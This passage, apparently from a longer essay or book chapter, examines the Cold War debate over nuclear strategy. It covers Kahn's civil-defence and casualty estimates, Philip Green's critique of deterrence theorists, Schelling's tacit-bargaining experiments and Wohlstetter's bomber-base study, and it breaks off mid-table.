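RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (R-322-RC, 1958) covers shelters, long-term fallout, economic recovery and possible civil-defence programmes. RAND funded the work itself, and Kahn and his colleagues spent about 18 months on it. Kahn then drew on it for his Princeton lectures, which became *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). That book sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010).

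Green listed four main assumptions behind the report: the size of the attack, the number of dead, the number of genetic casualties (people harmed by inherited radiation damage), and the effects on economic institutions. Kahn explained some of the reasoning to Congress in June 1959, in hearings printed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). The committee had asked its witnesses to consider a hypothetical attack. Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack* describes it as 263 bombs, with a total yield of 1,446 megatons, falling on 70 cities and 154 military bases. Civil-defence officials estimated that it would kill 23 million Americans outright and fatally injure another 25.9 million, together more than a quarter of the population.

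To estimate recovery, Kahn's group divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. Kahn thought it could probably survive the complete destruction of the A country and rebuild it in about ten years. He then told the committee that "we have no faith in that calculation", that nobody knew how to make it, and that he could not say whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

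The published conclusion was more confident. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) wrote that a thermonuclear war would be "a limited catastrophe", whose limits might depend sharply on what the country had done beforehand. He thought that for the next ten or fifteen years, and perhaps much longer, feasible defences could come "pretty close to preserving a reasonable semblance of our prewar society". But he told Congress that nobody knew whether the country could get through a war thirty years later, even if it spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

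The study supported two policies, one much more modest than the other. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed that the government spend around $500 million on civil defence. In the version he gave to Congress, $100 million would buy radiation meters, and $150 million would go to finding and equipping existing buildings that could protect people from fallout. Less than $200 million would pay for research and planning, and the government would put off any decision on a shelter programme costing billions until the research was done. Kahn thought inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives.

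RAND also hoped that civil defence would give the United States more freedom in its foreign policy. Type II deterrence relied on a threat to answer an attack on Western Europe with a nuclear first strike. It needed civil defence because Soviet leaders would believe the threat only if they thought Americans expected to survive the retaliation. Kahn testified that in 1959 the United States would still carry out the threat, but that under its current programmes a time would come when it would not.

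Casualty estimates are therefore an input to the critical-risk formula, this time with the United States as the attacker. In the earlier example, if civil defence cuts the attacker's loss from 90 to 30, the critical risk rises from 10% to 10/40, or 25%. An American government that accepted Kahn's figures would have more reason to strike first in a crisis, and its threats to do so would be more credible. Green thought this was Kahn's aim, and described him as wanting to show that a form of deterrence with an American first-strike capability was feasible.

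### Where the inputs came from

Green objected first that Kahn had not studied civil defence in a nuclear war, since there had never been one. Kahn had instead made "very complicated extrapolations based on arbitrary assumptions" that he and his colleagues had chosen. Green argued that "with this kind of 'data,' one can prove anything", because he considered most of the factors and ratios in the calculations figments of Kahn's imagination.

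This criticism is unfair when applied to the physical inputs, many of which came from years of weapons tests. Frank Shelton, the technical director of the Defense Atomic Support Agency, told the same hearings that a ten-megaton bomb exploding at ground level would bring down brick apartment houses within seven miles, and a one-megaton bomb within a little over three. Kahn showed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy how much such measurements mattered with the example of strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout that passes from grass to cows to milk and collects in children's bones. He said a cautious analyst working before the tests would have made the problem look a hundred times worse than it was, and would have been discussing whether to abandon American agriculture.

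Kahn's proposal for grading contaminated food shows how wrong an estimate can be before anyone has measured anything, and he had no measurements of how people would behave after a nuclear war. He suggested sorting food into four grades. Grade A, the cleanest, would go to children and pregnant women, and each later grade could be ten times as contaminated as the one before. Grade D would go only to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before they developed bone cancer. Kahn guessed that B food would cost five or ten cents a quart more than C food, but a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission told him the difference would be at least $50.

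The two guesses differ by a factor of at least 500, and no bomb test could show which was closer. Kahn admitted that if people refused to eat contaminated food, the country would not recover quickly. Green was right about such inputs. The forecast of a fast recovery depended on millions of frightened people accepting contaminated milk at a small discount, and Kahn had only his own impression that they would. Albert Wohlstetter's work on bomber bases relied much less on guesses like this, because the aircraft and airfields already existed.

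### From 2 to 90 million dead

Green also complained that Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. Kahn hardly ever repeated a figure, and Green could find no reason why the number changed from one place to another.

A wide range of casualty figures is not a mistake in itself, because the number of deaths would depend on the size of the attack, its targets and how much warning people had. Kahn's main conclusion was that it would also depend on their preparations. *On Thermonuclear War* has a table of "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states". *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post defending Kahn, points out that the table's recovery times vary by a factor of 100 depending on how much damage the cities suffer. An article from the Hoover Institution praises Kahn for showing that "disasters come in very different sizes".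 This was worth saying to readers who thought any nuclear war would kill everyone.

The word "likely" is harder to defend. An analyst can estimate 5 million deaths if the cities have been evacuated and 60 million if they haven't, without contradicting himself. To call either figure likely, he also needs a reason to expect that the cities will or won't be evacuated. Which figure he calls likely matters a great deal for Type II deterrence. Kahn told the committee that European estimates of the losses Americans would accept ran from 2 to 20 million. Deaths at the bottom of his own range would fall within those limits, so the American threat might be believable. At the top of the range, half the population would die and the threat would look like a bluff.

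Green concluded that Kahn's analysis was "non-replicable", since there was "no apparent principle behind his choice of data". Other analysts could repeat the arithmetic with Kahn's inputs, but they had no way to derive those inputs independently. If Kahn had used a rule, for example that 60% of the bombers and missiles American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have in 1965 would get through, a second analyst could have applied it, got the same attack and argued about the 60%. If the rule was only to choose a plausible attack, the second analyst might have chosen one three times as large, and neither could have shown that the other was wrong.

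Kahn came close to conceding this about his budget. In material he gave to Congress, he described his dollar recommendations as "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He was ready to defend them as a citizen, voter and taxpayer, but as an analyst he had to admit that there was "incomplete documentation". The death tolls were surely harder to document than budget items such as the price of radiation meters.

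### The missing interactions

Green took his most damaging evidence from Kahn's own *On Thermonuclear War*. Perhaps the most important point, Kahn wrote, was that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study". Green called this the most graphic example of self-declared inadequacy in the history of intellectual controversy.

Kahn's testimony shows more clearly what the group had left out. He considered three disasters separately. If fallout covered the country but there was no other damage, he believed that Americans could cope with the radioactivity, given cheap preparations for an attack of the size the committee was studying. If an enemy destroyed the largest cities after everyone had left, he thought Americans could rebuild them in ten years. If a third of the population died and nothing else happened, the other two-thirds "would not commit suicide" but would bury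 their dead, mourn and carry on. He then said that his group had never looked at what would happen if all three happened together. He believed, "moderately strongly", that the interactions would probably not be crucial in an attack of the committee's size, but was certain they would be very important in a larger one.

Some invented figures for food show why this matters. A country needs half its prewar food supply to keep its people alive. Fallout makes 30% of its farmland unusable, shortages of fuel and fertiliser cut the harvest on the remaining land by 30%, and damage to the railways leaves 30% of the harvested food to rot. Any one of these alone would leave 70% of the prewar supply, enough to keep everyone alive. All three together leave about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is too little to prevent a famine.

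Even the 34% figure assumes that none of the three losses makes the others worse. If the fuel shortage also stops working trains, 60% of the harvest may rot, and the supply drops to about 20%. An analyst can get from 70% to 34% by multiplication alone, but to estimate the further drop to 20% he needs to know how a wrecked economy works, and nobody had studied one on this scale.

Interactions can also make things better. If a third of the people in the example die, the survivors need only a third of the prewar supply, and 34% is just enough as long as the farmers and train drivers are not among the dead. So Kahn had some reason to say he couldn't tell which way his recovery estimate was wrong. But he had told the same committee that his group's calculations of the damage were more likely to be too low than too high, because they could not include effects the group had overlooked. If he believed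 that, he should have raised his estimates, or at least made the upper end of the range more prominent when he announced a limited catastrophe.

There was already some medical evidence of interactions. The record of the 1959 hearings includes a paper by E. L. Alpen of the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory, who cited experiments in which burns over 30% or more of the body appreciably reduced the dose of X-rays needed to kill. Two decades later, analysts still had no generally accepted way to calculate how often people would suffer such combined injuries. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that analysts usually counted only the effect most likely to kill people at a given distance. This seemed to work fairly well for immediate deaths and less well for later ones.

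Recovery was even harder to predict. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, also examined each kind of damage separately, and warned that the different kinds might combine to "produce new and unexpected hazards". According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the issues surrounding national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis" in 1979. Kahn can hardly be blamed for failing to solve in 1958 a problem that the government's analysts had not formulated twenty years later, and he did ask for money to research it. But this does mean Green was right that the 1958 study could not support a forecast of national recovery.

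### Kahn's defence of numbers

Kahn had invited this sort of criticism. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, adapted from his book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, complained that many of his critics objected to anyone's studying nuclear war in detail and that few of them examined how he had done it. He accepted that oversimplified models and misleading assumptions could lead an analyst to wrong conclusions, and said he would have expected critics "to work more effectively on the obvious methodological problems". Green did so two years later. Kahn liked to ask people who disliked his cold tone, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" That question does not answer Green's complaint that Kahn had made up the casualty figures.

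Kahn gave a better reply in the preface to *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage that John Wohlstetter reprints. He agreed that people were right to be suspicious of calculations, but thought analyses without numbers were just as misleading. He also thought numbers were the only way to communicate "even intuitive notions with any accuracy". He knew numbers could give a false appearance of certainty, and said he had tried to prevent this by often using words such as "might" and "about".

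Kahn was right that his opponents had casualty estimates too. He told Congress that 52 Nobel laureates had warned that nations would "cease to exist" if they did not renounce force. Senator Clinton Anderson mentioned an able scientist who expected one person to be left in the world three days after a nuclear war began. These are estimates of nearly 100% deaths, with no assumptions a reader could check. Kahn's readers could at least ask about the price of milk, or what would happen if several disasters struck at once. Kahn was candid enough to include in his own book some of the best evidence that Green used against him.

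Green answered that a conclusion looks more substantial when someone calculates it from premises than when they offer it as an opinion. "But assumptions are personal opinions too", he wrote, until someone gives a reason to believe them. An explicit guess can therefore do more harm than a vague one if it leads people to trust the result more than they would have trusted the person guessing. Kahn's "might" and "about" offer little protection, because they are the first words other people drop when they quote the figure.

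Calculation can also multiply errors. If an estimate of recovery time is the product of four guesses, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the estimate could be off by a factor of up to sixteen. The errors will usually partly cancel, but a reader can allow for them only if the analyst states how uncertain each guess is.

Even a very rough guess is useful if the decision would be the same over most of the range. Kahn's $500 million programme, for example, would save 200,000 lives on average, at $2,500 per life, if the chance of war was 1% and the programme would save 20 million lives in a war. If Kahn had overestimated the lives saved by a factor of 100, the cost would still be only $250,000 per life. A government could reasonably buy the meters without settling most of Green's objections, and writing the guess down makes this easy to see.

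Green thought the same uncertainty supported a different policy. If anything could happen in a nuclear war, he argued, the obvious response was to look desperately for ways to disarm, and he wondered why Kahn had not considered it. Kahn had in fact considered total disarmament, but rejected it because he thought a government could easily hide hundreds of bombs. Kahn's argument is serious, but neither it nor Green's conclusion depends on the casualty figures.

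Kahn's figures are much weaker support for bolder threats. If civil defence cut the deaths in a war from 90 million to 50 million but the chance of war rose from 1% to 2%, expected deaths would rise from 900,000 to 1 million. Kahn hoped that a country better able to survive a war would find it easier to deter the provocations that lead to one. Ellsberg's objection to Type II deterrence suggests that the risk of a Soviet first strike would rise instead. Even exact casualty figures could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about the likelihood of war.

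## Green on rational governments, bargaining experiments and expert authority

The likelihood of war depends partly on how governments behave in a crisis. Green thought that deterrence theorists should have investigated this behavior instead of assuming that governments are rational. According to Green, the writers who used formal game theory made this assumption openly, while Schelling and Kahn relied on a looser version of it without saying so.

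### How rational governments have to be

Green took a definition of "common sense" rationality from the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout. It requires the leaders' picture of the world to match the essentials of the world in which their decisions take effect. It also requires an outside analyst to see and judge the situation much as the leaders do. Otherwise an American economist could not work out what a rational Soviet official would choose.

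Deterrence needs more than this. In Green's words, it needs "most decision-makers most of the time, in all the major nuclear powers" to act rationally towards the ends of deterrence and no other ends, and to be well informed about the particular things that make it work. He called this a heroic assumption. Written out, it comes to something like this:

1. Leaders care more about avoiding nuclear war than about prestige, ideology or anything else they might gain by risking it.
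2. They know roughly what the enemy's forces could still do after an attack.
3. They understand which actions the enemy has threatened to punish, and they take the threat seriously.
4. The same is true of most of the other people who share in the decision, including military commanders.
5. All this holds in every major nuclear power, in nearly every crisis.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because small failure rates add up. If each of two governments meets the other conditions in 99% of crises, and their lapses are independent, the chance that neither lapses in twenty crises is about 67%.

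But a lapse need not lead to war, and Green seems to have overstated what deterrence needs. In the earlier example, an attacker with 10 to gain and 90 to lose holds back as long as he thinks retaliation is more than 10% likely. If the true chance is 80%, he can underestimate it by a factor of seven and still hold back. Deterrence can therefore survive a good deal of ignorance and confusion when peace is tolerable for both sides. The margin for error is much smaller when a government is desperate. If the would-be attacker is already losing a smaller war and his critical risk has risen to 50%, he will attack if he mistakes the 80% chance for 45%.

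Green doubted that leaders would be well informed. He argued that the pressures of the Cold War, "to say nothing of simple human frailty", distort how governments gather and pass on information. One can imagine an intelligence officer losing his job for underrating a Soviet threat, whereas overrating it would probably only lead to more bombers for the Air Force.

He also thought that choices that each look rational could add up to disaster. One of his examples was the American decision to acquire a clear first-strike capability, in the belief that the Soviet Union could not match it. Suppose such a move gains a government 2 units at its rival's expense and adds one percentage point to the chance of a war in which each side would lose 100. The added risk is an expected loss of 1, so the move looks worthwhile. If the rival then does the same, the gains cancel, the chance of war rises by two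 points in total, and each side is worse off by 2. A government that held back while its rival moved would do worse still, losing 3. Ten rounds in which both sides move would add 20 points to the chance of war.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma played out in steps. Rational governments would make every one of these moves, so the example does not show that governments are irrational. For anyone who expects rationality to keep the peace, that is arguably a bigger problem than irrationality would be. Green's other example, Eisenhower's statement that he had favoured using atomic bombs in Korea if China refused a truce, is weaker. China had no nuclear weapons in 1953, though its Soviet ally did, and deterrence theory doesn't predict much restraint towards a country that cannot retaliate in kind.

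Finally, Green objected to the practice of explaining world politics through decisions. He thought a historical process could have decisive results long before anyone faced a specific choice. By the time a president has to decide whether to fight for West Berlin, for example, his predecessors have promised to defend it and stationed troops there. His options may all be bad, and a model that starts with his payoff matrix leaves out how they became bad.

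The strategists' usual reply was that nuclear weapons make leaders careful. Green attributed a version of this reply to Glenn Snyder, who had reviewed the literature on national defence in 1962 and expected the responsibility of office to have a sobering effect. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), the two powers' ability to devastate each other had "apparently led to increased inhibitations" against using force on a large scale. Green, however, thought it patronising to suppose that someone like Barry Goldwater, the hawkish senator who ran for president in 1964, would have to adopt a liberal's idea of rational behaviour once in office.

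Snyder's reply has some merit, and the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis gave it some support. But the reply mostly concerns motives, and caution may not help a president who receives a false warning of attack. Fear of nuclear war discourages an attack made for gain, but it can encourage an attack made to avoid being struck first. In Ellsberg's example of the European missiles, the Soviet government might start the war out of fear rather than greed.

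Schelling had already allowed for some of this. He wrote in 1960 that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, and that an enemy needs a tolerable way out if he is not to react "like a trapped lion". He also warned that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who decides to defy it every reason to begin with an all-out attack. On this view, how much rationality deterrence needs depends partly on policy. A president can be less rational with submarines that can safely wait a day before firing than with missiles that he must launch within minutes or lose. Green's argument is more useful for comparing policies like these than for rejecting deterrence altogether, because two policies that work equally well with ideal leaders may work very differently with tired and badly informed ones.

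### Schelling's puzzles

Governments that are not perfectly rational calculators might still cooperate by other means. Schelling wanted to explain how enemies who cannot negotiate, or who don't believe each other, could keep a war limited. He called the process tacit bargaining and studied it by giving puzzles to what he described as an unscientific sample of respondents.

In one puzzle, two people separately divide $100 into piles labelled A and B, and each gets $100 if their divisions match. In another, each writes down a claim to part of a single $100. If the claims total no more than $100, both get what they claimed; otherwise, they get nothing. Green conflates these puzzles, but they test different things, because only in the second can one player gain at the other's expense. Schelling found similar answers to both, with 36 of 41 people dividing the piles equally and 36 of 40 claiming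 exactly $50.

Schelling also asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if neither had been able to suggest a place. Most of his respondents, many of whom probably lived around New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them would have gone there at noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning choices that stand out and that each person expects the other to notice too. A focal point need not be fair or even convenient. When two parachutists have to find each other with only a map, the one who lands farther from the obvious meeting place has to walk farther.

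The published answers make it possible to work out how often players would have succeeded if they had met at random.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | Success among Schelling's respondents | Success by pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name heads or tails; same prize for each | Heads (36 of 42) | 75% | 50% |
| Both divide $100 into two piles | 50–50 (36 of 41) | 77% | about 1% |
| Both name heads or tails; A wins $3 and B $2 for heads, the reverse for tails | Heads (16 of 22 A's, 15 of 22 B's) | 58% | 50% |
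| Three players each put A, B and C in order; the player whose letter comes first wins most | ABC (9 of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's, 14 of 16 C's) | 55% | 3% |

The 58% in the third puzzle is not far above the 50% expected by chance, though Schelling thought the players had done substantially better than chance. A one-dollar conflict of interest apparently removed most of the advantage people had when they wanted the same thing. The players with the letters did far better, although two of the three had to accept a smaller prize than the first. Alphabetical order is a much stronger convention than saying "heads" before "tails".

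Focal points can also be fragile. In one puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax without conferring, and most proposed to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. He compared this to noise drowning out a signal, and a real crisis contains far more noise than a questionnaire.

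### From puzzles to limited war

In the puzzle closest to war, each player commanded one of two armies on a map and had to occupy as much land as possible without a clash. Of the 43 players, 28 drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. Schelling inferred that armies, too, need a boundary that both sides can recognise. Troops who retreat to a river can plausibly stop there, but if they retreat a mile beyond it, the enemy has no reason to think they will stop. He saw the same pattern in ordinary bargaining. A negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold firm, but one who comes down to 49% looks as if he will keep conceding.

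Schelling applied this to limits that governments had observed. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. He thought "no gas" had worked because it was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea the combatants used only non-nuclear weapons and confined the fighting to the peninsula. He thought its coasts, its northern river boundary and the thirty-eighth parallel had helped them find limits. He expected governments to find it much harder to agree tacitly on a maximum size for atomic bombs than on using none.

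Green thought Schelling's bargaining experiments showed "brilliantly" how formal game theory differs from the way people really play, but he denied that they revealed much about the Cold War. The stakes were tiny or imaginary, and the players had a simple, impersonal relationship and no emotional or ideological involvement in the game. Above all, Green argued, the players were "so culturally homogeneous" that their agreement might reflect only what they already had in common, so Schelling had built into the experiments what he needed to prove.

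The objection about culture is strong against some of the puzzles, since a Russian who knew New York only from newspapers might go to the United Nations at nine in the morning. It is weaker against the river, which looks the same on a Russian map. Korea gives the objection no clear support, because American and Chinese commanders did stay within certain limits, but it is not very good evidence for Schelling either. Both sides' armies crossed the thirty-eighth parallel in the first year of the war, and the 1953 armistice line runs across it at an angle. Most places where armies stop are near a river, a ridge or an old border, so finding a focal point afterwards is an easier test than naming it in advance.

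Abbey (1991), in *Reading Between the Matrices*, drew a different conclusion from the importance of shared culture. If players coordinate because they know each other well and can imagine each other's thoughts, their success depends on local knowledge that a formal model can hardly contain. Abbey concluded that *The Strategy of Conflict* undermines the game-theoretic approach that readers usually take it to recommend. The economist Martin Shubik had made a similar point in a 1961 review, which Abbey quotes, writing that the book would have been stronger "had most of the references to game theory been deleted".

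Rapoport's review had made a similar point, and people at RAND also had doubts about applying game theory to diplomacy. Iklé and Leites (1961) wrote in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* that price theory and game theory seemed "of but limited use" for studying political negotiations. Their title implies that negotiators try to change what the other side wants, which Harding later criticised game theory for leaving out.

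### When players can threaten each other

Green pointed to the work of Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, psychologists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, to show that different conditions could give a different result. In *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*, Deutsch and Krauss (1962) used a game about two trucking companies, which is described in PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology*. One player runs Acme and the other runs Bolt. Each has a truck, a starting point and a destination, and earns more by delivering goods faster.

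Each company had two routes, one much longer than the other. The shorter route included a stretch of road wide enough for only one truck, and the trucks approached it from opposite ends, so one player had to let the other through. In some games, a player could hinder the other only by blocking the way. In others, one or both players also controlled a gate that could close the short route to the other's truck.

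Some invented figures illustrate the stakes. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points minus one for every second it takes. The short route takes 30 seconds, and the player who gives way loses another 10 seconds. That player earns 60 points and the other earns 70, so they average 65 each if they take turns giving way. If both shut their gates and take the long road, which takes 80 seconds, they earn 20 each. If they first spend a minute at the closed gates, each waiting for the other to give in, each ends with −40.

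*The Face of Bargaining*, an article on experiments with a two-person game of this kind, reports that players had the most trouble reaching agreement when both could make threats. They had somewhat less trouble when only one could, and earned as much as possible only when neither could. So the ability to threaten seems to have made bargaining harder, even when just one side had it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make the Cold War safer by giving both sides better threats.

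Green wrote that Deutsch had induced "something resembling real hostility" in his volunteers and had reached the opposite conclusions to Schelling's. He asked why anyone should believe one set of experiments and not the other. But the results do not really contradict each other. Schelling's players had strong reason to agree and no way to hurt each other, while Deutsch's players with gates could hurt each other repeatedly with little loss to themselves. People may well find focal points easily in the first situation and quarrel in the second.

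The gates are also a poor model of nuclear deterrence. A player who closes one loses some time and can reopen it in the next round, so little discourages players from carrying out threats or defying them. A government that carries out a nuclear threat may lose its cities. The experiment is probably more relevant to trade disputes, blockades and the small provocations of a cold war than to a first strike.

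Green's own objections apply here too. Deutsch and Krauss's players presumably shared a culture, and the small stakes may have made them more aggressive. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* cites a 1966 study by Gallo, who ran the same type of trucking game and found that pairs playing for money cooperated more than pairs playing for imaginary points. If larger stakes make people more careful, that favours Snyder's view of leaders, but it is weak evidence because the stakes in a nuclear war are so much larger than a few dollars.

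Schelling had claimed less for his puzzles than Green suggested. He wrote that they gave "no new strong sense of probability" that a war could stay limited, and that the examples of Korea and poison gas were more persuasive on that point than his whole analysis. He meant the puzzles to show where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, if there was one. In a footnote about a more elaborate war game he hoped someone would build, he denied that a laboratory could simulate limited war or that its results could be applied directly to the outside world. He called such experiments "basic research" into how people signal their intentions and perceive each other's.

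Schelling had also raised two of Green's objections himself. One of his questions for future experiments was whether players of similar temperament and cultural background would reach stable outcomes more easily than very different players. He also thought hostility mattered if it kept a player from seeing what the other meant, and he cited an earlier experiment by Deutsch in which this seems to have happened. People who had played uncooperatively against a cooperative partner got a second turn, in which they could have cooperated in return. Instead, they tended to attribute their partner's behaviour to indifference or a failure to understand the game, and their bad opinion of him hardened.

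That experiment is more worrying for Schelling's ideas about war than the trucking game is, because it concerns the signals themselves. If a government stops its army at a river to show restraint, but the enemy reads this as weakness or confusion, the river won't limit the war.

The next step was to have people play governments. Schelling's *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* (1961) discusses games in which participants represent countries, sometimes in an imagined crisis over Berlin, and act as they believe those countries would. This makes the games more realistic, but meeting Green's main objection would have required Soviet players, because an American playing the Soviet leader still relies on an American's idea of Soviet leaders.

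Green's stronger criticism was that Schelling moved too quickly from puzzles to policy. The experiments appear in *The Strategy of Conflict* alongside remarks on Korea, nuclear weapons and retaliation, and a reader could easily miss the sentence about probability. Schelling's caveats are clear, but most of them concern what the experiments prove, not the advice about war that surrounds them.

### Did the policy come before the theory?

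Green believed that the strategists had chosen their policy before they had a theory for it. He wrote that their analyses were ways of "logically describing—but not of validating" policies they already supported, and that their supposedly academic examples always showed the benefits of deterrence. He suspected that some of them misused their professional standing because they wanted influence. He also said that their expertise was tied to the outlook of what the sociologist C. Wright Mills had called the power elite.

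Green's main example was Schelling, who had written that his interest in pure theory came almost entirely from practical problems and that he had never kept the two apart in his thinking. According to Green, *The Strategy of Conflict* presents tacit bargaining and mutual deterrence as possible ways to organise world politics, while Schelling's later work, including *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961, with Morton Halperin), presents them as the best ways and shows only disdain for general disarmament.

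Admirers of the theory have described its origins similarly. Achen and Snidal, in the 1989 article that Amadae quotes, praised it for having "repeatedly taken inspiration from the most pressing policy questions of the day", from bomber bases in the 1950s to missile defence in the 1980s. Medical researchers also start from diseases they want to cure, and that is no reason to think less of a vaccine.

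A motive does not make an argument invalid. If Schelling had invented the critical-risk formula purely to please the Air Force, the algebra would be just as correct. But motives matter when an analyst has to choose assumptions that nobody can check. Regulators require a company testing its own drug to state in advance what it will measure, because a hopeful researcher can easily pick whichever measure makes the drug look good. A strategist can choose the numbers in a payoff matrix just as freely, and no regulator constrains him. Readers who know which policy he prefers have good reason to ask how other payoffs would change the result, as they would with Kahn's casualty figures.

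One way to test Green's charge is to ask whether the theory ever led to conclusions its authors disliked. Amadae offers a possible case. On her account, Schelling modelled the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction, in which each side keeps enough protected weapons to devastate the other and seeks nothing more. She argues that the model favours the opposing policy of preparing to fight and prevail at every level of war. Jimmy Carter, who had entered office hoping for disarmament, adopted that policy in Presidential Directive 59 in 1980.

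If she is right about the logic, the theory had implications that Schelling would have rejected, so it did not just express what its authors already believed. But the history also gives Green some support. Supporters of two opposed nuclear policies used similar reasoning for decades, and neither group had to give way on mathematical grounds. They disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted and whether a nuclear war could stay under control, and both sides had to make those judgements outside the model.

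### Experts and citizens

Green's democratic objection to the strategists rested on his view that nuclear strategy is not very technical. Apart from classified material, he saw nothing in it beyond "any competent intellectual". The main disputes, such as whether to seek a first-strike capability or rely on a small retaliatory force, seemed to him largely political, because a person's answers depend partly on what sort of world that person hopes to see. He thought the strategists left citizens with no standing to disagree by presenting their own answers as scientific findings.

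Others shared Green's worry. An essay in The New York Review of Books called the defence strategists "the new elite of our global military establishment" and described the country's reliance on them as exaggerated but seemingly inescapable, because atomic weapons were so complex. Green also argued that because experts have more prestige and earn more than amateurs, bright people interested in a subject have a reason to become experts in it, whether or not there is much expertise to acquire. He cited the political scientist David Truman, who had argued that access to officials chiefly determines which groups can take part effectively in democratic politics. If Truman was right, a reputation for being scientific gives experts political power.

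A strategist could answer that some of the questions are technical. How many bombers would survive an attack on their bases depends on warning times, the strength of shelters and the accuracy of missiles, not on a citizen's hopes for the world. He could add that civilian strategists had made the subject more open to public debate. Schelling complained in 1960 that strategy had almost no academic counterpart, and that much of the theory prompted by military problems might never be openly published. Before the civilians entered the field, generals and officials had made most of these judgements in private. Green could attack Kahn and Schelling in such detail only because they had published their reasoning.

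This reply is partly right, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint. Open publication helps citizens only if they feel entitled to argue with what they read. We would need evidence about the public to know whether the strategists' manner silenced people. Nuclear weapons were a prominent issue in the 1964 presidential campaign, so voters had not left the subject entirely to the strategists.

The charge affects how much deference the strategists deserved, not whether their theory is true, since a sound theory can still have bad effects on public debate. They deserved more deference on some questions than on others. An analyst may know better than anyone else that a certain missile would tempt the Soviet Union to strike first, but he has no special knowledge of whether defending West Berlin is worth a 1% risk of fifty million deaths.

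Green wanted scholars to return to more traditional tasks: setting out the alternatives systematically, drawing out what common-sense statements imply, and showing how much of what passes for knowledge is conjecture. Ellsberg had claimed something similar for his own framework, which he called a machine for asking useful questions, and his analysis of the European missiles did all three tasks. Green nevertheless named him among the strategists whose writings depended on the borrowed authority of an academic discipline.

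## Wohlstetter's bomber-base study as the defence

Albert Wohlstetter had a better answer to the critics than most of his colleagues did. Between 1951 and 1953 he led a RAND study of where the Air Force should base its nuclear bombers. He maintained that the study was empirical and did not draw on game theory, and that the Air Force examined it for months before acting on it. If he was right, the objections to payoff matrices and invented utilities do not apply to some of the strategists' best work.

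### Two wartime scientists against RAND

P.M.S. Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, was one of the founders of operational research, the wartime study of how to use existing forces better. According to American Heritage, its practitioners worked out theories to explain data from the latest operations, then used those theories to predict what would happen next. Around 1961 Blackett attacked Wohlstetter, Brodie and other American strategists, who studied wars that had not happened and so had no data from them. According to Wohlstetter, Blackett blamed game theory for a good deal of harm and thought RAND's work had no military relevance.

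Blackett also accused the strategists of wanting the West to prepare for anything the Soviet Union could do, while expecting Soviet planners to rely on the West's peaceful intentions. In a passage that Solly Zuckerman later quoted in The New York Review of Books, he called it absurd to expect an enemy to base its policy on "our own estimate of our moral character".

Zuckerman, who had moved from research on apes to advising Allied commanders on bombing, revived the attack in 1985. Reviewing Gregg Herken's history of the nuclear strategists for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that they had applied game theory and probability to "theoretical situations which they had usually invented for themselves". He thought they had swayed public opinion but had little, if any, direct influence on nuclear weapons. He added that commanders needed people who understood logistics, tactics and the limits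 of their equipment.

Wohlstetter had already replied to Blackett in "Sin and Games in America", published in 1964 in a collection edited by Martin Shubik. He replied to Zuckerman in a long, angry letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that game theory had "played no role at all" in the base study. Neither critic had examined the study, which Wohlstetter considered the best evidence against them. After the letter, Zuckerman admitted that he had never heard of it until he read Herken's book. Blackett could not have read it when he made his charge, because it was still Top Secret.

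### The Air Force's question

In the spring of 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to base its bombers for the rest of the decade. Zarate and Sokolski recount that Charles Hitch offered the problem to Wohlstetter, who at first thought it was routine logistics but changed his mind over a weekend. Congress had already voted $3.5 billion for bases under the existing plan. Wohlstetter's main colleagues were the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz.

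The force consisted mostly of B-47 jets, which did not have the range to attack the Soviet Union from the United States unaided. Their targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases. In his 1985 letter, Wohlstetter put the B-47's combat radius, the distance it could fly, drop its bombs and still get home without refuelling, at 2,100 nautical miles, and the number of aircraft at about 1,500. The final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), gave a radius of 1,750 nautical miles and about 1,600 aircraft, including a reconnaissance version.

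The Air Force had planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime and to send them to about 70 bases overseas once war began. About half of the overseas bases would be operating bases, where the bombers would return after each raid and wait for the next. The team compared four broad ways of basing the bombers.

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | Main attraction | Main drawback |
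|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases close to the Soviet Union | Short flights to the targets | Soviet aircraft can reach the bases easily |
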